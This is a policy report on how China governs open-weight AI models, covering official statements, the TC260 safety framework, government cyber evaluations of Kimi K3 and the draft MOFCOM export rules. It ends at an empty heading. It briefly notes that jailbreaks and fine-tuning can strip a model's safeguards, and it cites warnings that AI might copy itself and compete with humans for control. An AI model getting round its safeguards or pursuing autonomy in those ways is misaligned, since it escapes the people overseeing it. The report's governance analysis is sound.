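# The Chinese government's policy on open-source AI and its international governance

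## What has the Chinese government said about open-source AI?

The Chinese government promotes open-source artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 it has urged other countries to share AI technology openly, and at home it has told ministries and provinces to support the people who build and share it. In the same policy documents, it insists that AI stay "secure and controllable". Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have published the strongest freely downloadable models in the world. Openness and control begin to conflict once a model could help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, because anyone can download a published model.

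### Open weights and API access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights online. Graham Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that anyone with enough computing power can then download the model and use it however they like, including for cyberattacks. The most capable models may need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The training data and code often stay private, but Chinese officials still call such models "open source". They use the term broadly for shared code, tools, data and models, though since 2025 it has mostly meant open weights.

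The alternative is API access, where the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send requests over the internet. The company can then refuse a request, fix a safeguard or close an account. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through an API, then went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that users of a foreign closed model send their data abroad and can be cut off by its owner at any time, while a ministry or bank that holds the weights can run the model offline.

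Nobody can recall published weights. Cheung and Wang add that once other people have modified the files and passed them along, neither the developer nor the regulator can trace them. Built-in safeguards are also unreliable after release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, users can get past them by fine-tuning (brief further training) or jailbreaking (prompts written to defeat the model's refusals). A government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation therefore has to act before the weights are published, so it matters whether Beijing has a release norm, meaning a shared rule or expectation about when a developer may publish weights.

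### Who speaks for Beijing

At least seven bodies make statements on AI in the name of the Chinese party-state, and their texts differ a good deal in force.

| Body | Role | Texts that bear on open-source AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party leadership | Sets priorities for the whole state | Xi Jinping's speeches; proposals for the Five-Year Plans | Political direction to officials |
| State Council | China's cabinet | 2017 AI plan; "AI+" opinions of 2025 | Instructions to ministries and provinces |
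| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning | AI cooperation plan of July 2026 | Programme of work and appeal to other countries |
| Foreign ministry | Diplomacy | Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | Appeal to other countries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of online content and generative AI services | Generative AI regulation of 2023 | Binds companies that serve the Chinese public |
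| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee | AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Technology export controls | Export catalogue | Binds exporters |

Only the CAC and MOFCOM entries are binding rules for companies. The Five-Year Plans are less like law than they appear. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the party's Central Committee first approves a list of priorities, and the National People's Congress then turns it into a more detailed outline. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* treats the plans as high-level roadmaps and notes that their name changed in 2006 from a Chinese word for a prescriptive plan to one for guidance. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue that the plans still shape industrial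 priorities, public investment and what local governments do.

Matt Sheehan (2026) observes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* that people across the system also quote Xi's words in regulatory fights and grant applications, because a project tied to them stands a better chance. But neither speeches nor Five-Year Plans specify whether a developer may upload a particular model. Bodies that promote AI or China's standing abroad produce most of the language about openness, while other bodies issue the binding rules.

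### The official wording, 2017 to 2026

The Chinese government called for both openness and control in its first national AI plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017 and DigiChina translated in *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The last of the plan's four basic principles is headed "Open-Source and Open". Under it, the State Council called for companies, universities and research institutes to share and innovate jointly, and for technology to pass in both directions between civilian and military users. Elsewhere in the plan, it asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Large language models did not yet exist, so the drafters did not have model weights in mind.

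In March 2021, the 14th Five-Year Plan became the first to include open source, though its policy covered software in general rather than AI specifically. The government backed open-source communities and, according to Jin and colleagues, wider sharing of software, hardware designs, datasets and application services. Jamestown Foundation's *Open Source Technology and PRC National Strategy* traces the government's interest in open source to 2020 and to worries about relying on Western platforms.

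Xi took the message abroad in October 2023, when he announced an initiative on AI governance. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains the broadest statement on openness in the series, a call for countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". Taken literally, that would cover every AI technology, and the ministry attached no schedule or exception. The next sentence criticizes countries that form "exclusive groups" to hold others back, which suggests that the ministry was thinking more about American export policy than about the release of any particular model. The next paragraph calls for testing according to risk level, "tiered and category-based management" and AI that always remains under human control. The ministry did not explain how the two paragraphs fit together.

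The fullest international statement followed on 26 July 2025, when the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a thirteen-point programme, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Point 5 concerns open source and proposes:

- cross-border open-source communities and "secure, reliable" open-source platforms;
- a compliance system for open source, with technical safety guidelines for the communities;
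- open sharing of technical documentation and API documentation;
- better compatibility between upstream and downstream products, and "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources".

Point 10, on safety, includes proposals to "explore categorized and tiered management approaches", set up a system for testing AI risks, and share information about threats. Point 12, on help for developing countries, also includes a proposal for platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

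The plan comes closest to limiting openness with the word "non-sensitive," which it does not define. It does not list sensitive resources, give a test for identifying them, or name anyone to decide. The weights of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of ability) could therefore count as either sensitive or non-sensitive. For the tiers in point 10, the plan does not specify how many there would be, what would place a model in one, or whether publishing weights would make a difference. The plan never mentions weights. The documentation that point 5 would have developers share includes API documentation, which companies with entirely closed models also publish because their customers need it to write software.

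A month later, the State Council sent its "AI+" opinions, translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), to all provincial governments and ministries. In item 11, it tells them to cultivate open-source projects, to bring together models, tools and datasets and open them up, and to set up ways to evaluate and reward contributions. It also says universities should let open-source work count towards students' course credits and the recognition of faculty achievements. In the section on global cooperation, the State Council wants AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible" so that poorer countries can build up their own abilities. The overall requirements list "openness and sharing" next to "security and controllability", and a later item calls for better security assessment and filing (registration with the authorities). The document's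 numerical targets, such as a 70 per cent penetration rate for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, concern adoption rather than the release of models.

The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, briefly mentions open source. The National People's Congress approved it in March 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). In the plan, the government commits to strengthening the domestic open-source ecosystem and to speeding up the building of global open-source technology systems and communities. In a separate chapter, it promises stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and tiered management of how people apply new technologies. The plan does not connect that chapter to open models.

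### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time and gave a speech that Sheehan considers his most detailed public discussion of AI to date. The timing drew attention to open models because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which topped a coding leaderboard, the day before. Moonshot uploaded the model's weights ten days after the speech.

*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the official English text, consists mainly of four "observations". In the first, Xi urged his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he asked for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", backed by laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end, he also called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for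 constantly refining them as the technology advances.

The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some commentators took the first of these passages as proof that China would keep its models open. Webster disputes that reading because Xi followed the call for openness directly with the demand for control. Chinese policy has paired development with security before. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and the generative AI regulation commits the state to "equal emphasis" on both. Webster also argues that the phrase about open source dates from the 2017 plan, so it means more than open weights, and that the speech closes with a warning about loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing embraces open models and has not yet decided how to balance them against security.

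The point about 2017 is the weakest of these, because Webster grants that the phrase now refers to open weights. Its age does show that Xi was repeating a stock phrase. Sheehan also calls the speech's only line on open source a restatement of the status quo, and finds it very close to the line in the 2023 initiative. He had expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully committed to open source, given that open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a pitch to foreign countries. He also cautions that "openness" in Chinese official language often refers to trade and investment.

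Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds the repetition more significant. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she reads it as a sign that China is not ready to abandon open source, when many people were predicting that it would. But she also expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may publish. So readers who find Xi's support for openness significant and those who find it routine largely agree on what could come next.

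The demand for control is also ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". According to Sheehan's history of the term, "controllable" referred in the 2010s to the state's control over its own technology. In the early 2020s it also came to mean humanity's control over AI, and officials now use it for industrial systems too. "Emergency response" may have less to do with runaway AI than it seems, since China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, calls the demand Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But she thinks it is unclear whether the leadership shares the worries of foreign safety researchers.

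On the day of the speech, the NDRC and other departments released an Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, including "open-source ecosystem sharing" and collaboration on AI safety governance. The NDRC invites countries to build international open-source communities together within an "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed" global ecosystem, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A separate AI ethics plan, issued the same day under the industry ministry's guidance, again calls for "categorized and tiered" risk prevention, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

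### Support without a release rule

For nine years, the Chinese government has promised to support open source. A commitment about model weights would differ from these promises because it would have to specify which models it covers, based on their capabilities or the amount of computing used to train them, and who decides. It could allow developers to keep publishing models up to a certain level of capability, or it could prohibit publication until a named authority has tested the model for risks such as its usefulness in cyberattacks.

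Neither kind of commitment appears in any of the texts from the 2017 plan to Xi's speech, or in the official accounts of the NDRC's plan. "Tiered management" could become such a commitment, but in August 2026 Cheung and Wang found tiered rules for open-weight models only in discussions among legal scholars and in party media, not yet in legislation.

None of these documents shows that Beijing has accepted a limit on publishing powerful models, or guarantees Chinese developers that they can publish them. The state can go on encouraging open source, funding communities and rewarding contributors while it stops the release of the country's few strongest models. Officials were discussing such a step when Xi spoke. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report from nine days earlier that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their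 most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release.

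## Why does Beijing favour open models, and what dangers does it see in them?

Open models help China in four main ways. They let China do more with a limited supply of chips, give Chinese chipmakers models to design for, win users abroad, and let Chinese organisations run AI without a foreign supplier. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others. Official thinking about the dangers is easiest to find in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 issued in 2024 and revised in 2025.

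### Making scarce chips go further

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chip shortages make openness attractive because a company that offers its model through an API must run every customer's request on chips it owns or rents. If it publishes the weights, customers and cloud firms can run the model on their own chips. Webster gives this as one reason Chinese startups publish their weights, since with few chips they struggle to serve users and train the next model at the same time.

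Outsiders also do some of the development work for free. Jin and colleagues compared official open releases with versions that outsiders had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals. The gain was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so frontier developers benefit less.

Chinese developers have also designed their models to need less computing. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread switch to "mixture of experts" designs, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time.

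The chip shortage caused by US export controls may help explain why official Chinese support for open source grew, but not why it began, since the State Council had endorsed open source in 2017, five years before the controls. Jin and colleagues studied how often developers "forked" language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, or made their own copies to work on. Around major US policy events, China-associated projects each gained an average of 0.143 extra forks a week, or about one for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for US-associated projects. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. This is a correlation, and it concerns developers rather than officials.

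The benefit to Chinese chipmakers is harder to document. Published weights let any chipmaker tune its hardware and software to a popular model without negotiating with the model's owner, and a popular model that runs well on Chinese chips gives people a reason to buy them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) at least links open release to chips, proposing in a single sentence both to release AI technologies "under open-source terms" and to jointly develop "AI chips, frameworks, and software". Huawei set a precedent with OpenHarmony, an open operating system it developed after US restrictions limited its access to parts of Android. But Meinhardt and colleagues report only that Chinese developers optimise for the chips they can get, which does not show that open models have increased chip sales.

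### Users abroad and independence at home

Chinese models have spread quickly. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63 per cent of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones.

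Those figures are worldwide, and they don't show how many users live in the developing countries Chinese diplomats have in mind. Downloads also don't measure use, because nobody can count what people run on their own machines. The evidence from particular countries is more anecdotal. Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, and the Chinese government has promoted model sharing through its regular forum with African states. Singapore, a rich country, chose Qwen as the base for its national language model.

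Some of China's gains from such users are commercial. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen may buy more from Chinese cloud companies and think better of China generally. Cheap open models also undercut American companies' prices. They help China diplomatically too, because officials can contrast Chinese sharing with American export controls on chips.

Open models let Chinese organisations run their own copies instead of relying on foreign suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of public bodies to meet their security requirements. Foreign users do not always gain the same independence. An African ministry that uses DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud, for example, still depends on a foreign supplier,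 even though the weights are public.

### What the companies want

Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish their models, so the government did not have to order them to. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. The state has mostly helped indirectly, by training engineers, funding research and supporting computing infrastructure, though some local governments now pay for open-source work.

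A strong open release brings a startup publicity, which helps it raise money and recruit researchers. Alibaba can use free models to draw customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, so they work with companies that supply the computing. Meinhardt and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows how profitable these strategies will be.

Competition also influences whether companies release their models openly. Baidu's chief executive had been one of the loudest defenders of closed models in China, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. ByteDance has published some models but keeps its top ones closed, and Alibaba has released some Qwen models openly and kept others closed. A company that can sell access to its best model has less reason to give it away, whatever the government says about openness. If the commercial case for open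 releases weakened, Beijing would have to decide how much to pay for something it now gets almost free.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both are guidance, not law. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the committee.

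| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; harms from its use | The same two, plus wider effects on society and the environment |
| Grading | General call to grade AI systems | Five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious |
| Guidelines arranged by | Who acts: developers, service providers, users | Stage in the life of an AI system |
| Open source | A remedy for supply-chain risk | Also a source of risk |

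Version 1.0 mentions open source only once, in its advice on supply chains. TC260 listed the risk that "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools, and proposed open source as part of the response. The committee also noted that flaws in a foundation model (a general model on which others build) pass to the models derived from it, but it did not distinguish between open and closed models.

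Several of the remedies in the first version assume that a provider keeps control of its model. TC260 wanted providers to restrict services to their intended purpose, trace a system's users to prevent weapons-making, and reserve the right to cut off customers who misused it. A provider can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the weights. Some of the other advice would still work, such as testing before release and registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning ability.

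A year later, the drafters took open models into account when they revised the framework. The national computer emergency response centre organised the revision with research institutes and companies, under the direction of the CAC. The revised framework's acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The preface attributes the update to advances that had gone "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily. It gives two examples, the arrival of strong reasoning models and the open release of efficient, lightweight ones, which had made AI much easier to deploy. People can run a small model on an ordinary computer without opening an account with a provider, so its use escapes the controls on which much of version 1.0 relied.

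The drafters tie two dangers specifically to open models. The first is that thousands of applications built on the same open model can all inherit its flaws, and the model's developer cannot force a fix on them. The second is that open foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights.

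Version 2.0 also contains longer warnings about weapons and loss of control, but these concern AI in general. It says that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists could extract, especially from a model connected to a system that looks up documents. It also says that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Both warnings appeared in shorter form in 2024, when TC260 treated open source purely as a benefit, so they are weak evidence of alarm about published weights.

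Still, openness affects which remedies for those dangers would work. The drafters recommend keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, as TC260 had in version 1.0. If a developer does this before publishing a model, every downloaded copy will lack the data, although someone could try to add it back. For loss of control, the drafters suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These depend on whoever is running the system, because the original developer can't shut down other people's copies.

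The main technical remedy for open models is better assessment of how security flaws spread from them. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it does nothing about criminals who deliberately retrain a model. According to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, TC260 has also asked developers and open-source communities to work together more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. Sector regulators are responsible for adapting the five risk levels to their own fields. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the criteria for these levels as the system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, and they do not include whether the public can download the weights.

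Tse and colleagues go further than TC260 in a framework produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes some of China's strongest open models. They argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds for models they intend to publish, because they cannot later use monitoring and account bans to catch what testing missed. They also note that nobody has yet defined risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They leave loss of control off their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

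TC260's guidance may become binding. The committee drafted a plan for supporting standards four months after version 1.0 of its framework, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer think China is likely to turn such guidance into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States. Although the framework has an official English translation, they read it as mainly a guide for Chinese officials and companies. If so, it is better evidence of what worries the bureaucracy than a purely diplomatic text. But they think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

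### Do open weights threaten party control?

Some observers expect the Communist Party to turn against open models because a dissident could download one, strip out its censorship and use it to organise opposition or produce propaganda. This expectation has some basis, since the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content.

Webster doubts that this will cause a crackdown. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts, so the authorities could probably trace the effort whether or not it involved AI. Chinese developers also build some political restrictions into the weights, and services that host models inside China face extensive censorship rules. The most capable models also need expensive hardware. Webster adds that discontent strong enough to overcome these barriers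 would endanger the party even without AI.

The point about hardware is weaker than the rest, because Chinese companies also publish small models, some of which can run on a phone, and a propagandist may not need the best one. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into the weights. Tse and colleagues add that people who run a model themselves can remove the labels that mark its output as AI-generated, which makes propaganda and deepfakes harder to trace. But none of this gets a message past the platforms. Webster's argument is strongest on distribution, which the state still controls inside China even when it does not control the models.

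*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on open-weight releases, points out that Chinese rules for AI services give the government no power to recall model copies held abroad. Foreign critics of the party can use those copies freely, though they would still need a way to reach people inside China.

Webster also infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, since the government could have stopped their publication. The releases may partly reflect how closely officials examined those models, and they do not show what officials would do with a stronger one. Webster thinks it "entirely possible" that cyber threats to Chinese interests will eventually lead Beijing to restrict open releases, and considers them a more likely cause than political dissent.

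### Kimi K3 and the cyber threat

Kimi K3 is a useful test of how close that point might be. Moonshot published its weights in July 2026 under a custom licence. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight model in the world at the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks before its weights were released, and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which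 an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over completely required 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

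UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and directed it to do so. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way through. The results were preliminary, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone. The model's safeguards did not stop it attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off some safeguards on the US models, so comparing them with Kimi K3 shows differences in ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get a closed model to do.

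UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on a set of shorter tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models also cost less to run, at an estimated $46 for a full-length attempt on the simulated network with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the comparable closed models. UK AISI cautioned that open developers might not reproduce the unusually large jump that closed models had made in April 2026, and planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

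Webster cites Kimi K3's lag as a reason Beijing may not yet see a cyber threat large enough to justify a clampdown. The lag is only partly reassuring. An open model adds less danger if criminals can already get help from a better closed one, but closed providers can refuse requests and ban accounts. A poorly defended Chinese hospital is also exposed to whatever an open model can do, however far ahead American models are. Meinhardt and colleagues think a major incident or national security threat could lead the government to restrict open models quickly.

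## Which models may Chinese developers release, and which need permission?

No general Chinese rule requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Since 16 October 2026, however, developers have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting certain AI technologies, including the largest models. A draft revision of the export catalogue would require licences for these models, though MOFCOM promises to license open releases almost as soon as developers file. A company installing the same model for a single foreign customer would have to go through the ordinary application process.

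### Services and weights in domestic law

China's main rules on generative AI are the interim measures that the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. They regulate services rather than models. According to the *Regulatory Overview* in a company's Hong Kong listing document, they cover anyone who uses generative AI to supply text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report.

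Article 2 of the measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and uploading weights is not in itself a service to that public. Publishing a model therefore does not give DeepSeek these duties, though running a chatbot in China does. If another company downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them, that company becomes the provider and has to do the paperwork. The measures let the CAC control what Chinese users see, but not which weights go abroad.

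China has no general AI law, though legal scholars have drafted several. Teams led by Zhang Linghan at the China University of Political Science and Law and Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences both proposed reducing open-source developers' liability under certain conditions. Zhou's team also proposed requiring permits for AI products and services on a "negative list" and regulating everything else more lightly.

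### Proposals and closed-door talks in 2026

Scholars then debated how to regulate open weights specifically, as Cheung and Wang describe. In May 2026, Chen Bing proposed three tiers, with light rules for ordinary models, a security review for stronger ones and no open release for the most sensitive. This system would require someone to classify every model. Huang Li proposed a negative list, under which the state must name the exceptions and developers are free to release all other models. The draft MOFCOM published in October works more like a negative list, but it applies only to exports.

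Officials began meeting companies privately in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported the talks in early July. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises that report and adds two ideas that went well beyond licensing. Officials might make stealing or leaking proprietary AI technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law, and they might restrict funding for AI startups. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported later that month that MOFCOM was also consulting chip companies and that the controls might cover training data and chip designs.

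The timing could reflect security concerns, retaliation or both. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, which might worry any government. RANE also notes that on 12 June the US Commerce Department had blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gave Beijing a reason to respond in kind.

Chinese AI companies had an interest in resisting broad controls, because many of their users are abroad. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations, say that companies raised many concerns, that the published draft reflects them well, and that the drafters kept adjusting the AI items over several months to keep up with the industry. Their account appears in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian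 has reason to present the process as friendly to business, but the draft does leave API access alone and make open release easier, and these are the two main ways Chinese models reach foreign users. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, leaders of Chinese labs likewise reported no government pressure to close their models, even while news of possible export limits was circulating.

### Announcement No. 48: a draft and a duty

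On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 (2026), which contains a draft for comment and a duty that took effect immediately.

The draft would revise the export catalogue. According to CSET, which translated the 2025 version, the catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export from China and a much longer list of restricted ones. The ministries propose to add 40 technologies, prohibiting exports of 14 and restricting exports of 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment on the scope, thresholds and planned exemptions.

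The duty is registration. From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on MOFCOM's online system before it exports any technology on the draft list. It has to register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licenses technology held in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
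- receives a specific instruction from MOFCOM to register.

The registration requirement also covers exports that a company has begun but not finished. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then enters details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. These details suit a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination. Registration is not a licence, and for now the announcement requires only registration, even for items that the draft would prohibit.

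The catalogue may not stay in draft for long, and its thresholds could still change. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found neither an amended draft nor a final version on the ministry's pages on 28 October. The previous two revisions took about a year and about six months to go from draft to final text, so a final catalogue before the end of 2026 would be quick.

### The AI items

The following summary of the annex's main AI entries draws on Token Runner's item-by-item reading, Yuyuan Tantian's account and the ministry's own explanation.

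| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted |
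| Large models above a threshold of computing, size or ranking | Restricted |
| Other advanced agents, with thresholds of 20-step plans, 60 agents at once and 200 tools | Restricted |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and advanced packaging | Restricted |
| Technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips | Restricted |

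"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's data security law, and core data is the more sensitive. A model of any size falls under the controls if it is trained on either kind.

The draft covers other large models if they took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also gives the 2-trillion figure in its summary of the draft.

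Some Chinese models already exceed that size. *Ten-Trillion-Parameter Models Are Destined to Be Caged*, an August article in TMTPost, puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Kimi K3 would probably have met the ranking test too, since the risk consultancy AKE reported in *China* (2026) that independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. But the ministries exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release or published papers. Kimi K3's weights can therefore keep circulating, while a successor of the same size would come under the controls.

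The ranking test is harder to apply than the other two. Models rank differently on different leaderboards, and a developer may not know how a new model will rank until others have tested it. A small, efficient model could meet the test the month it is released and drop out of the top ten by the next quarter.

### One model, four routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese company trains a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). It trains the model on 30 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, about two to produce a prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. That gives

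6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

about one-eleventh of the computing threshold. The company would need to train the model on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. With 2.5 trillion parameters, though, the model exceeds the size threshold and is restricted.

A company could stay below the size threshold by cutting the model to 1.9 trillion parameters, but a strong enough result on public evaluations would still make it subject to the controls. A conventional model with 500 billion parameters, all active, would stay below the 2-trillion-parameter threshold but exceed the computing threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

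The restriction's effect depends on how the company takes the 2.5-trillion-parameter model abroad. MOFCOM's spokesperson set out the routes in *MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), which CCTV News published.

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| It installs the model on a foreign client's servers | Ordinary licence |
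| It runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Foreign customers use it through an API | Outside the controls on model exports |

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A client abroad that has the weights in its own data centre holds the technology, while an API customer receives only the model's answers. The company keeps the technology when it runs the model on its own overseas cloud, and the spokesperson describes the risk in that case as relatively controllable. Apps, websites and lightweight versions that run on a user's device are also outside the model controls.

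For open release, the spokesperson promises "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so that developers can export basically as soon as they file. The same applies to some other activities, such as joint research abroad and work on international standards, and members of the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help. Developers still need a licence and have to file for it before they publish, so the ministry would learn of a powerful release in advance.

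The exemption for public technology could also let a company avoid the slower ordinary licence for its model's weights, if it is willing to give them away. If the company publishes the weights under an automatic licence, they enter the public domain and the foreign client can download them. Unpublished training methods or a customised version might still need permission.

### The first registrations

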